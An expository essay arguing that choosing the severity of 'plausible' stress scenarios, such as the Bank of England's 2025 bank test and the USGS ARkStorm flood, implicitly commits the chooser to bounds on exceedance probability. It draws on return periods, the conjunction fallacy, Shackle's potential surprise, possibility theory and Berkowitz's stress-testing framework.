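# Hidden probability judgments in choosing "plausible" stress scenarios

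## Stress scenarios and the claim that they need no probabilities

A stress scenario is a description of an adverse event, or a sequence of events, that people assume happens in order to work out its consequences. A bank supervisor supposes a deep recession and calculates how much capital the banks would lose. An emergency planner supposes a great flood and estimates the damage to homes and how many people would have to leave. Severity is how bad the scenario is on a stated scale, such as the unemployment rate, dollars of damage or days without electricity. The Bank for International Settlements (2001), which serves central banks, described stress tests as tools that firms use to gauge their vulnerability to "exceptional but plausible events". "Plausible" has several senses, and much of the dispute about these exercises is about which one a speaker means.

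In March 2025 the Bank of England set out a scenario for seven banking groups that together provide 75% of lending to the British economy. Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes geopolitical tension that breaks up world trade, which shrinks by 20%, and a 300% rise in gas prices. Inflation jumps, central banks raise interest rates, and the Bank's own policy rate reaches 8%. British output falls by 5%, unemployment peaks at 8.5% and house prices drop by 28%. The banks and the Bank of England then estimated how five years of this would affect the banks' balance sheets. The usual measure is the CET1 ratio, roughly shareholders' equity as a share of assets weighted by their riskiness. Across the seven groups it fell from 14.5% to a low of 11.0%, according to Mondaq's *Bank of England published Financial Stability Report*, and stayed above the required minimum.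 The results feed into decisions about how much spare capital each bank must hold, so a harsher scenario can cost a bank money.

The flood example is ARkStorm, short for "Atmospheric River 1,000", a hypothetical winter storm in California that the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) published in 2011. USGS based it on the winter of 1861–62, when one storm after another struck the state for 45 days, according to USGS's *ARkStorm*. A team of 117 scientists, engineers, insurance experts and utility employees worked out what a comparable storm would do today. In USGS's *Overview of the ARkStorm scenario*, water covers a stretch of the Central Valley 300 miles long and at least 20 miles wide, and as many as 1.5 million people may have to evacuate. Direct property losses come to nearly $400 billion and lost business to another $325 billion.

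### Deterministic and probabilistic methods

Both exercises are deterministic, meaning that the analyst fixes one event and calculates its consequences. A probabilistic model instead considers many events and weights them by how likely they are. Insurers' catastrophe models for windstorms, for instance, start from a database of events, which Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *The evolving face of cat models* describes as large, typically synthetic and covering a long period. The modeller gives every event a frequency, calculates the loss from each, and combines the results into an average annual loss and a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount.

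Some products combine probability estimates with scenarios chosen by the user. The terrorism model that the firm AIR released after the attacks of September 2001 had one component that estimated the frequency and cost of attacks, and another that calculated the damage from an attack the user specified (Insurance Journal, *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk*, 2003).

In banking, the probabilistic counterpart of a stress test is value-at-risk, a statistical estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period. For example, a bank might calculate the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A stress test addresses a simpler question, such as this one from Fender, Gibson and Mosser's *An International Survey of Stress Tests*: how much will the firm's holdings change in value if "the stock market falls 20 percent"?

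### The case for leaving probabilities out

The case for calling stress tests probability-neutral, meaning that they rest on no view of how likely their scenarios are, depends mostly on that "if". An engineer can say that a bridge would collapse under a 60-tonne lorry without having any opinion about whether such a lorry will ever turn up. The statement is conditional, so its truth doesn't depend on how likely the lorry is.

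The people who write scenarios say much the same about their own work. The Bank of England calls its 2025 scenario "not a forecast" and "not a set of events that is expected, or likely, to materialise". The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* includes a similar disclaimer; US unemployment reaches 10% in the harsher of its scenarios. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *Stress testing at major financial institutions* (2005) found a similar attitude among firms that run tests for their own purposes. A group of central banks collected about 960 tests from 64 banks and securities firms in 16 countries, then interviewed some of the firms. Practitioners were "generally ambivalent about the need to assign probabilities", and the committee warned readers not to treat the tests as a record of what firms thought likely.

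This attitude makes practical sense. In the earlier survey, which Fender and his co-authors summarised, several risk managers said they learned most from running the same scenario month after month. If the loss from an unchanged shock doubles between March and April, the bank has taken on more risk. The shock's probability hardly matters for that comparison. Managers kept some scenarios in use even when economic conditions made the events unlikely in the near term.

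Another argument for stress scenarios is that the data needed to estimate probabilities can be misleading or missing. Value-at-risk models rely on past correlations between prices, which can fail just when a bank needs them. Government bond yields in the United States, Europe and Japan are not tightly linked in normal times, yet in 1994 they rose together, and a model built on historical correlations could not have measured that risk. A currency pegged to the dollar may barely move for years and then lose a large part of its value at once. A new financial product has no price history at all. Terrorism is harder still. Business Insurance's *WTC attack drives efforts to quantify terrorism risks* (2006) noted that modellers did not know how often attacks would occur and lacked the century of records available for natural catastrophes. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2014) therefore described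 deterministic modelling as a compromise. An insurer can apply the damage footprint of a specified bomb to a specified building and calculate its loss with some confidence, without first having to assume how often bombings occur.

All this is fair, and a scenario is often more useful than a made-up number, but the argument covers only the working out of a scenario's consequences. Calculating the effects of a 20% fall in share prices requires no probability, but someone still had to choose share prices and the 20%. Fender and colleagues likewise wrote that because stress tests do without statistical relationships, risk managers have to make "informed judgments about the appropriate design and plausibility" of the scenarios. The Committee on the Global Financial System also found that some firms did need to attach probabilities, including those that used hypothetical scenarios to allocate capital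 or test business plans and so intended to act on the results.

### Exceedance probability and return period

Hydrologists have long had terms for how rare a given severity is. The exceedance probability of a scenario is the probability that an event at least as severe occurs within a stated period, usually a year. The return period (or recurrence interval), in years, is one divided by the annual exceedance probability. USGS's *100-year flood* gives the example of a river that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of reaching a peak flow of at least 15,000 cubic feet per second at a certain measuring station. That flow has an annual exceedance probability of 1% and a return period of 100 years.

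The terms have since spread to finance. *A Forward‐Looking Evaluation of Risk*, a chapter on stress testing in a book about financial risk management, credits the idea of the return period to the statistician Emil Gumbel, writing in 1958. It recommends using return periods to define extreme events more precisely, since calling them events of "low probability" helps little without specifying how low.

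"1 in 100 years" is easy to misread as a timetable. It means 1% a year, every year, including the year after a flood. Over a longer span the chance adds up, though not by simple addition. If the return period is T years, the chance of getting through one year without such an event is 1 − 1/T. The chance of getting through N years in a row is that number multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − 1/T)^N. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one event:

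P(at least one in N years) = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

A recession with a return period of 25 years has a 4% chance of occurring in any given year. If a bank executive expects to stay in the job for three years, the chance of avoiding such a recession is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.885, which leaves an 11.5% chance of facing at least one. The chance that a 1-in-200-year flood hits a warehouse during a ten-year lease is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) gives a 39.5% chance that a 100-year flood will occur during the 50-year life of a flood-control project.

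| Return period | Annual exceedance probability | At least one in 3 years | At least one in 10 years | At least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4% | 11.5% | 33.5% | 87.0% |
| 100 years | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

The same severity can therefore sound remote or rather close depending on the period that the speaker has in mind, which is why an exceedance probability without a period means nothing. (Even a full century does not guarantee a 100-year flood. The expected number is one, but the chance of seeing at least one is only about 63%.)

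The formula assumes that the annual chance stays the same and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption holds exactly for rivers. For example, a new dam or a town built on former fields changes the annual chance. The assumptions fit economies even less well, because a recession can last several years and leave banks weaker for the next shock. The formula's results for a bank are therefore approximations.

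### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A figure like "1% a year" can mean two things. It can be a long-run frequency, in which case, USGS explains, a flood with that probability would occur about 10,000 times in a million years. It can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is, given their evidence, that the event will happen. Someone whose degree of belief in a recession next year is 4% should be willing to pay up to about £4 for a ticket that returns £100 if the recession comes. A degree of belief doesn't require a long run, so people can hold one about an event that has never happened and could happen only once.

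For floods, the two readings mostly agree because hydrologists have records. They want at least ten years of measurements before estimating a return period, and strongly prefer thirty. Even so, the estimates involve judgment. A hydrologist who estimates a river's 500-year flow from sixty years of measurements has extended a curve far past the data, and USGS warns that its estimates of the 100-year flood change as new measurements arrive, especially after a huge flood.

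The frequency reading is much harder to apply to the Bank of England's scenario, because there is no long series of comparable years in which world trade broke up and gas prices quadrupled. When the Bank writes that such events are not "likely", it is most naturally read as stating a belief informed by history. Often no reliable frequency exists, but that does not show that the people choosing the scenario have no degree of belief about it. They may have a vague one, better expressed as a range than as a single number.

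### Why the exact scenario is the wrong target

Any exact scenario has a probability close to zero. The chance that British output falls by 5% and not by 4.9% or 5.1%, while unemployment peaks at precisely 8.5% and house prices drop by precisely 28%, is tiny, and every further detail makes it smaller. The same is true of a mild scenario and of the best forecast that any economist could write. The probability of an exact path therefore cannot be used to distinguish a shallow recession from a ruinous one, or to decide which of them a bank should prepare for, so the fact that a scenario will never happen exactly as written is no reason to dismiss the question of how likely it is.

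The useful question is how likely we are to see events at least as bad as the scenario. An engineer designing a levee for a flow of 15,000 cubic feet per second wants to know how often the river will reach or exceed that flow. The Bank of England similarly describes its scenario as severe and broad enough to test resilience to "a range of adverse shocks". The trade war in it represents a class of events that would hurt the banks at least as much.

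"As much or more" has an obvious meaning for a river, but for a recession somebody has to choose the scale, and the choice can alter the answer. If the scale were capital lost, the class would include every five-year path that lowers the banks' CET1 ratio by at least 3.5 percentage points, whatever the cause. A scale based on unemployment would give a different class. In *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026), Juan Matias De Lucchi argues that the American test leaves out a recession in which interest rates stay high and banks take losses on their bonds. Such a recession might raise unemployment less than the official scenario does and still harm the banks more.

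In the ARkStorm scenario, rainfall in many places exceeds levels that occur there on average once in 500 to 1,000 years. These return periods for individual places do not give a return period for the storm as a whole. ARkStorm nevertheless judges the storm to have roughly the same annual probability as a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California, the subject of an earlier scenario by the same authors.

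The probability of a bank's scenario is seldom this easy to see, and severities vary a good deal. When central banks surveyed stress tests in 2000, twenty banks reported a scenario named after Black Monday, the stock market crash of October 1987. They assumed falls in American share prices ranging from 4% to 36%. Some of the spread came from the time horizon, since one bank might use a single day and another the whole fall from peak to trough. But over any one horizon, a 36% fall is rarer than a 4% fall, and each has some exceedance probability whether or not the bank has tried to estimate it.

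A choice of severity can also reflect things other than likelihood, such as how much loss an institution will tolerate and what protection costs. The 1% flood became the American regulatory standard, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, because it seemed "a fair balance between protecting the public and overly stringent regulation". In that case, the probability was explicit, and officials weighed it against the burden of regulation. A supervisor who chooses 8.5% unemployment as severe but plausible, and rejects 15% as too remote, has also set a limit on how rare an event to consider, but without stating a probability.

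## What "plausible" can mean

A supervisor who calls 8.5% unemployment plausible and 15% too remote could mean several different things. Futures researchers, who write scenarios, often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably (van der Helm, 2006, *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*). *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it, even though scenario writers treat it as a requirement.

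"Plausible" usually has one of five meanings: possible, coherent, precedented, likely enough or unsurprising. The differences are clearest for an event that has never happened but could happen in an obvious way. Suppose that every large bank in a country buys security software from the same supplier, which sends out a defective update overnight. The computers that authorise payments won't restart, engineers have to repair them one at a time, and the banks can't make payments for two weeks. No software fault has ever caused this in any country.

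### Possible

A scenario is possible if someone can describe at least one chain of causes that leads to it from present conditions without breaking a law of nature or contradicting a known fact. The outage easily meets this test. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, note that "possible" can mean feasible (it is possible *to* disable the banks this way) or consistent with what someone knows (it is possible *that* the banks will fail this way). A causal path establishes feasibility and usually consistency as well.

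If a scenario is possible in this sense, that implies almost nothing about its probability, except that nobody can justify putting it at zero. The test also admits far too many scenarios. If a bad update can stop payments for two weeks, a worse one can stop them for six. Unemployment of 15% is possible, and so is 30%. The test excludes nonsensical scenarios, but it gives a supervisor no reason to stop at one severity rather than go on to the next.

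### Coherent

A scenario is coherent if no part contradicts another and the later events are what one would expect given the earlier ones. A version of the Bank of England's scenario in which gas prices quadrupled and inflation fell would need a detailed explanation of why inflation fell.

The relation to probability is easy to state exactly. For a cause A and an effect B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

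Coherence concerns the second factor. If the defective update goes out, a two-week outage might have a 50% chance of following. But if the chance of such an update is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of the whole story is 1 in 2,000 a year. The outage is plausible in this sense, but P(A) can't be inferred from its coherence.

Because P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, two events together can never be more probable than either alone. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break it, including professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations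 sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Everyone chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

Adding the invasion can only make the event less likely, because relations might also break down for some other reason. Yet it more than tripled the average estimate. The researchers found the same pattern in a question about oil consumption, and in one about a flood that they had asked Canadian students earlier that year.

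| Event in 1983 | Who estimated | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

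(The averages are geometric means, which suit answers that differ by factors of ten or a hundred.)

Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than to judge how likely both are together. This conditional probability, the second factor in the formula, is higher than the product people are asked to estimate, so relying on it raises their estimates.

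The first group of forecasters may have failed in imagination rather than logic. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and someone who had not thought about Poland could reasonably raise the estimate when reminded of it. Another experiment in the same paper isn't open to this explanation, because each participant saw both statements. It asked 115 students which was more probable about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the second statement instead gave the age to an unrelated Mr G., which removed the causal link, 29% made the error.

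Another objection came from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Jason Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts his argument that many such biases disappear when the question asks for frequencies, such as how many people in a hundred, instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that some ways of asking reduced the errors. Asking for frequencies is useful for estimating heart attacks, which can be counted across many people. It is harder to apply to stress scenarios, because there aren't hundreds of trade wars to count and a scenario normally presents one story about one crisis.

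A cause was most likely to raise people's estimates when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to them unprompted. Good scenario writers supply causes much like these. As they add causes and consequences, the story becomes more coherent, and in that sense more plausible, but less probable. A bank needs this detail to calculate its losses, but it makes the story a poor guide to how often something at least as bad will happen.

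Stories also make an outcome that needs several likely steps seem more probable than one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A plan that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of succeeding. If a payments system can break down in twenty independent ways, each with a 2% chance over the next decade, the chance of at least one breakdown is 1 − 0.98^20, which is also 33%. The plan sounds more likely than a breakdown because each of its steps is likely, while each way the system could break down is unlikely.

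### Precedented

A scenario is precedented if something at least as severe has happened before within a stated reference class, which is the set of past cases used for comparison. Whether the bank outage is precedented depends on the class. There is no precedent among software faults that stopped a whole country's payments for two weeks. If the class is faulty updates that disabled computers around the world at once, there is a precedent from July 2024, when an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. If the class is long interruptions to banking from any cause, Ireland had a much worse one in 1970, when a labour dispute closed its main banks for about six months.

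A precedent carries some information about probability. An event that happened once in the last fifty years is probably not a one-in-a-million event, if conditions haven't changed much. The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it looks. An event with a return period of fifty years, or a 2% chance each year, has a 36% chance of not occurring in a fifty-year period (0.98^50). Precedented events can also be rarer than unprecedented ones. ARkStorm, for instance, is a very rare storm even though it has a precedent in the winter of 1861–62.

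The rule "nothing worse than we have seen", which appeals to supervisors because it sounds factual, makes a stress test's severity depend on the length of the record. A country with thirty years of usable data will tend to get a milder test than one with a hundred, even if the two face the same risks.

### Likely enough

"Plausible" can mean "likely enough", which is a judgment about probability by definition. The European Central Bank, for example, defines plausibility as likelihood. In this sense, a scenario is plausible if the probability of an outcome at least as severe, over a stated period, is above a stated threshold. This requires a scale of severity as well as a period and a threshold. If the threshold is 1% a year, a 1-in-25-year recession is plausible but a 1-in-500-year recession is not. Both are plausible if the threshold is 0.1% a year.

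There is no long record from which to calculate the probability of the outage. A careful expert might put it between 0.1% and 3% a year. If the threshold is 1%, that range is too wide to determine whether the scenario counts as plausible.

Some writers treat plausibility as purely qualitative because of this difficulty. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) review the definitions in use and instead see plausibility as a measure of uncertainty that combines likelihood with a judgment about the knowledge behind it. They want analysts to state both an imprecise probability, such as a range, and how strong the supporting knowledge is. An analyst might then rate a 100-year flood on a well-measured river "about 1%, strong knowledge" and the outage "0.1% to 3%, weak knowledge".

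This seems right, partly because it distinguishes between two people who would both call an event implausible, one because decades of data show that it is rare and the other because the subject is unfamiliar. The second person should find out more, but the word "implausible" alone doesn't show that.

Words are also a bad way to communicate a threshold. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility", a phrase close in meaning to "plausible". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

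Intelligence agencies have since tried to standardize the meanings. The US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 standards define "remote" as a probability of 1% to 5%. If that is the probability in a single year, the return period is 20 to 100 years. The 1% flood is just frequent enough to count as remote, so a scenario rejected as "remote" could be one that most people will experience in their lifetime.

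Even when a report defines its probability terms, readers may ignore the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from a report in which "very likely" meant more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. The volunteers' estimates clustered towards the middle of the scale, even among those who could consult the definitions.

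### Unsurprising

The English economist George Shackle wanted a measure of belief that was not a probability. He set out his theory of potential surprise in the 1940s and 1950s. In it, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened and they still saw the world as they do now. Potential surprise ranges from zero, for an outcome that little or nothing seems to prevent, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, suggests 10 as the maximum. A scenario is plausible in this sense if its potential surprise stays below some limit.

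The outage does fairly well on this test because the question is about the obstacles to an event, not its past record. An engineer who knows how banks buy software might give it a 2, while a banker who has never considered the matter might give it an 8. The scale is purely psychological, so no external fact can show which of them is wrong.

An outcome can be unsurprising and still be improbable. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has one chance in a million of winning, but no winning number would surprise anyone, since one of them has to win.

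Shackle's main complaint about probabilities was that they must add up to one. Suppose a planner gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and then thinks of a fourth that deserves 10%. The first three probabilities have to shrink, perhaps to 45%, 27% and 18%, although the planner has no new evidence against any of those outcomes. A planner who had given them surprise values of 0, 2 and 5 could add a fourth at 3 without changing the others.

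The usual reply is to reserve some probability for "anything else". Derbyshire objects that nobody knows how much to reserve, and that people tend to reserve too little. For example, people's estimate of the chance of being late tomorrow is typically lower than the sum of their estimates for each cause, such as oversleeping or getting stuck in traffic.

This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to list every scenario and give each a share of the total. It matters less for an exceedance probability, which needs only two categories: next year the country's payments either stop for two weeks or more, or they don't. The first category already includes causes nobody has thought of. Those causes make its probability hard to estimate, which is a reason to give a wide range. Derbyshire anticipates a reply along these lines and answers that any estimate still rests on present knowledge, whereas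 Shackle's approach prompts people to look for possibilities they have missed. That is a good argument for using surprise to find scenarios, but it has less bearing on what someone commits to by accepting one severity and rejecting a worse one.

### Possibility theory

Shackle's idea now has exact rules. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, credit Shackle with pioneering what became possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, later rediscovered independently. The theory gives every outcome a degree of possibility between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get a 1. Shackle's surprise is the same scale upside down. For a set of outcomes, only the most possible member counts:

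Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

A second measure, necessity, expresses how certain something is: N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Suppose an analyst assigns a possibility of 1 to a year with no serious outage, 0.6 to an outage of one to thirteen days, and 0.2 to an outage of two weeks or longer. These add up to 1.8, which is allowed. The possibility of some serious outage is 0.6, the larger of the two outage figures. Its necessity is 0, because a year without one is fully possible. An analyst who knew nothing would give all three outcomes a 1, and no single set of probabilities can express that ignorance.

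Whether the 0.2 implies a probability depends on how one reads it. It may be purely ordinal, meaning only that a long outage would be more surprising than a short one. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, reads such a number as an upper limit, so the probability of a long outage could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Dubois and Prade also describe the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's scale, which ranks disbelief in whole numbers. One can read rank k as a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is small. With ε = 0.1, an event of rank 7 has a probability of about one in ten million. The maximum rule makes sense on this reading, since the chance that at least one of two rare events occurs has the same order of magnitude as the chance of the more likely one.

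So possibility theory avoids probability altogether only on the ordinal reading, which ranks scenarios but doesn't set a cut-off for plausibility. It ranks a four-week outage as at least as surprising as a two-week one, which is already obvious, and a supervisor still has to get the cut-off from somewhere else. Adding events to a story can't make it more possible, either. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in possibility theory, so an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break can't be more possible than the break alone.

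Many scenario planners avoid numbers for practical reasons. Ha-Duong quotes Adam Kahane of the oil company Shell, who explained that the company wrote several "more or less equally plausible" scenarios so that nobody would dismiss one out of hand, and that people tend to grab onto numbers and ignore the larger message. According to Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Shell had learned in the 1970s that probabilities discouraged participants from examining damaging futures that seemed unlikely. These are sound reasons for keeping numbers out of a workshop, but "equally plausible" is already a comparison. To make it explicit, Ha-Duong proposes that a set of three futures should contain one with a possibility of 1, and that any extreme ones should have a possibility of about one third. If possibility is read as an upper limit on probability,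 one third is just high enough to allow all three futures to be equally probable.

The dispute over "plausibility" and "probability" has lasted for decades and partly reflects a division between people who see scenario work as a science and people who see it as an art. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject choosing between the two ideas and recommend combining them in various ways. Some combination is hard to avoid in a stress test. A writer can produce a possible and coherent story for 8.5% unemployment and an equally good one for 15%, so anyone who accepts only the first must be relying on precedent, likelihood or surprise, or on a reason unrelated to plausibility, such as cost.

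## The argument that choosing a severity is a probability judgment

Suppose a supervisor tests banks against 8.5% unemployment and rejects 15% as too remote. The argument that this choice is already a probability judgment has five steps.

1. However bad a scenario is, someone can nearly always describe a worse one.
2. The person choosing the scenario has to stop at some severity.
3. The reason they give for stopping there is that anything worse is too remote.
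4. "Too remote" is a claim about exceedance probability. It means that the chance of an event at least that bad, over some period, is too low to deserve attention.
5. So the choice commits the chooser to bounds on that probability, even if they never work out a number.

To make the bounds explicit, write p(s) for the annual exceedance probability of severity s, and t for the threshold below which the supervisor stops paying attention. Accepting 8.5% unemployment and rejecting 15% then amounts to

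p(15%) < t ≤ p(8.5%)

If t is 1% a year, the supervisor believes that unemployment reaches 8.5% at least once a century on average, and that it reaches 15% less often than that. These bounds are loose, since the yearly chance of reaching 8.5% could be 1% or 10%, and the yearly chance of reaching 15% could be 0.9% or one in a million.

Supervisors seldom state t, but their other decisions can help us infer it. Suppose the same supervisor requires banks to protect their data centres against a 1-in-200-year flood. If an event can be left out only because it is too unlikely, then either 15% unemployment has a probability below 0.5% a year or the supervisor should be testing it too.

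A person can be committed to a claim without having thought of it. Anyone who believes that a red box is heavier than a blue one, and the blue one heavier than a green one, is committed to the red box being heavier than the green one, even if they have never compared the two. Similarly, a supervisor who calls 15% unemployment too remote may never have had a probability in mind, but they can't then comfortably agree that it might happen every thirty years or so.

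### Berkowitz's complaint

Jeremy Berkowitz, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, made a related complaint about banks in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999). At the time, banks typically ran a value-at-risk model and a separate set of stress tests. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Stress Tests* (2005) describes how they used the tests to cover unlikely events that the model missed. Only the model's results came with probabilities, and Berkowitz asked how a manager should use the two sets of results together. A stress scenario might bankrupt the company and still be "so unlikely as to be irrelevant". A manager who can't tell whether it is doesn't know how much weight to give the result. Berkowitz had heard that some firms generally ignored their stress tests for this reason.

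Regulators have a similar problem. They can reject a test as too mild if, for example, it uses shocks of one or two standard deviations, which are fairly common. But they can't certify that a test is severe enough unless they and the bank agree on the probabilities of events that are very rare or have never happened.

Berkowitz's remedy is to put the scenarios inside the risk model. Such a model combines a distribution of possible movements in interest rates, share prices and so on with pricing rules that turn each movement into a gain or loss for the bank. A computer draws a movement at random, prices the bank's holdings, and repeats this many times to build a forecast of losses. Berkowitz adds a second distribution that describes the crisis. On each draw, the computer uses the crisis distribution with probability α and the ordinary one with probability 1 − α. The pricing rules stay the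 same, and the output is a single forecast. If there are several scenarios, each gets its own probability and the ordinary distribution gets the remainder. The probability of a crisis can also change over time, for example by rising after unusual market movements.

Suppose a bank's ordinary model gives a 1% chance of losing more than £1 billion in a year, while in the crisis the chance is 60%. If α, the probability of the crisis, is 2%, the combined chance is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%. If α is 0.1%, the combined chance is about 1.06%. The same scenario can therefore more than double the bank's estimated risk or barely change it, depending on α, which a conventional stress test leaves out.

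(Berkowitz also offers a proof that the best forecast is not, in general, a weighted average of the ordinary forecast and the stressed one. This is hard to square with the remedy, because drawing from the two distributions in this way produces exactly such an average.)

The manager now has to choose α, and Berkowitz admits that it may be subjective. In return, the bank can backtest its model by comparing the forecasts with what later happened. Backtesting is less useful for rare crises, however. The chance of twenty years without a crisis is 67% if the true probability of one is 2% a year, and 90% if it is 0.5%, so twenty quiet years are weak evidence about which figure is right. The remedy does put α in writing, where a regulator or a colleague can dispute it.

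Berkowitz objected that stress results lack probabilities and argued that someone should supply them, but did not claim that choosing a severity reveals a belief. The paper ends by remarking that one might assume stress results have at least implicit probabilities attached, but that this "need not be the case". The five-step argument makes the stronger claim that the chooser has already supplied part of the answer, so it needs more support.

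### Scales that have a maximum

Some scales of severity have a maximum. A share price can't fall by more than 100%, and a hospital that tests its generators by assuming a complete loss of mains power can't assume a bigger loss. Anyone who tests the maximum has no worse case to reject, and so doesn't need to judge how rare one would be. Usually, though, they must still choose a severity on another scale. The hospital, for example, must also decide whether the power stays off for a day or a fortnight.

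The best-known attempt to rely on a physical limit concerns rain. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants to withstand the floods from "probable maximum precipitation", officially the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a given place over a given time. If rainfall had a known limit, engineers could design for it without judging how likely it was. But the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that real storms had exceeded some of the estimated maximums. Its committee wanted to redefine the term as a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", and roughly estimated that the current figures correspond to annual probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.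 Engineers who thought they were designing for a limit had in effect been designing for an unknown probability in that range.

A maximum also has to be low enough to be useful. The mathematician David van Dantzig advised the Dutch government on its dikes after a disastrous flood in 1953. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he reported an earlier committee's conclusion that floods have no absolute upper limit, and added that a limit of, say, 40 metres would be no different in practice from having none. Any dike that might realistically be built therefore has some chance of being too low.

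An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing a single severity. They could calculate the banks' losses at 6% unemployment, 7%, 8% and so on up to 30%, and publish the whole curve. This is a good way to stay neutral about probability, and more supervisors could probably use it. It stops working when someone has to use the curve to set a capital requirement, because a bank must hold a definite amount of capital.

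### Stopping for other reasons

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people stop because anything worse is too remote. They often have other reasons.

One way to choose a severity is to follow tradition. According to van Dantzig, until a few decades before the 1953 flood, Dutch engineers built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed at each place. An engineer could follow this custom without any view of how often a higher flood would come. On 1 February 1953, the sea rose far above the highest level known in the country's history and broke the dikes in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died.

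The custom did have an exceedance probability. If conditions are stable and years are independent, the highest flood in a run of years is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that next year's flood will exceed the record of the previous n years is therefore 1/(n + 1). With 65 years of records, it is 1 in 66, or 1.5%. This is a fact about floods and records, and the engineer could have followed the custom without believing it or even thinking about it.

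A scenario may also be chosen for its teaching value. For example, a planner might write an exercise in which a flood closes two of a town's three bridges, so that the police and the ambulance service have to share the remaining one. If the flood closed all three, there would be nothing to coordinate, so the planner may leave out the worse flood even if they think it quite likely. Similarly, a risk manager may choose a scenario for comparison, repeating an old one every month to see whether the bank's exposure has grown.

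Other tests are designed to find a breaking point. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, requires them to run reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from the failure of its business and works back to the circumstances that would cause it. The bank's weaknesses determine the severity, so the bank doesn't need to decide in advance what is plausible. But the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) also requires the bank to "assess the likelihood" of those circumstances, and to take precautions if the risk of failure is unacceptably high. The bank therefore judges probability after it has found the scenario, when it has to decide whether to act. This fits Berkowitz's complaint that it is impossible to act on the results of a stress test without probabilities.

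In these cases, an observer can't infer from the severity that the chooser thought worse events were too rare to matter. The five-step argument therefore applies only when the chooser defends a stress scenario by saying that anything worse is implausible.

### How much "too remote" commits someone to

Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, published by the European Central Bank, use "plausibility" to mean likelihood. In that sense, anyone who calls 15% unemployment implausible is calling it unlikely. Someone could instead mean only that the scenario's story is incoherent, without judging how likely 15% is, but a flaw in one story doesn't justify ruling out every other way unemployment could reach 15%.

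A supervisor can't choose a cut-off just by ranking severities by likelihood. They might reply that they have no probability for either figure and just think 15% is less likely than 8.5%, but that ranking is equally consistent with stopping at 7% or going on to 10%.

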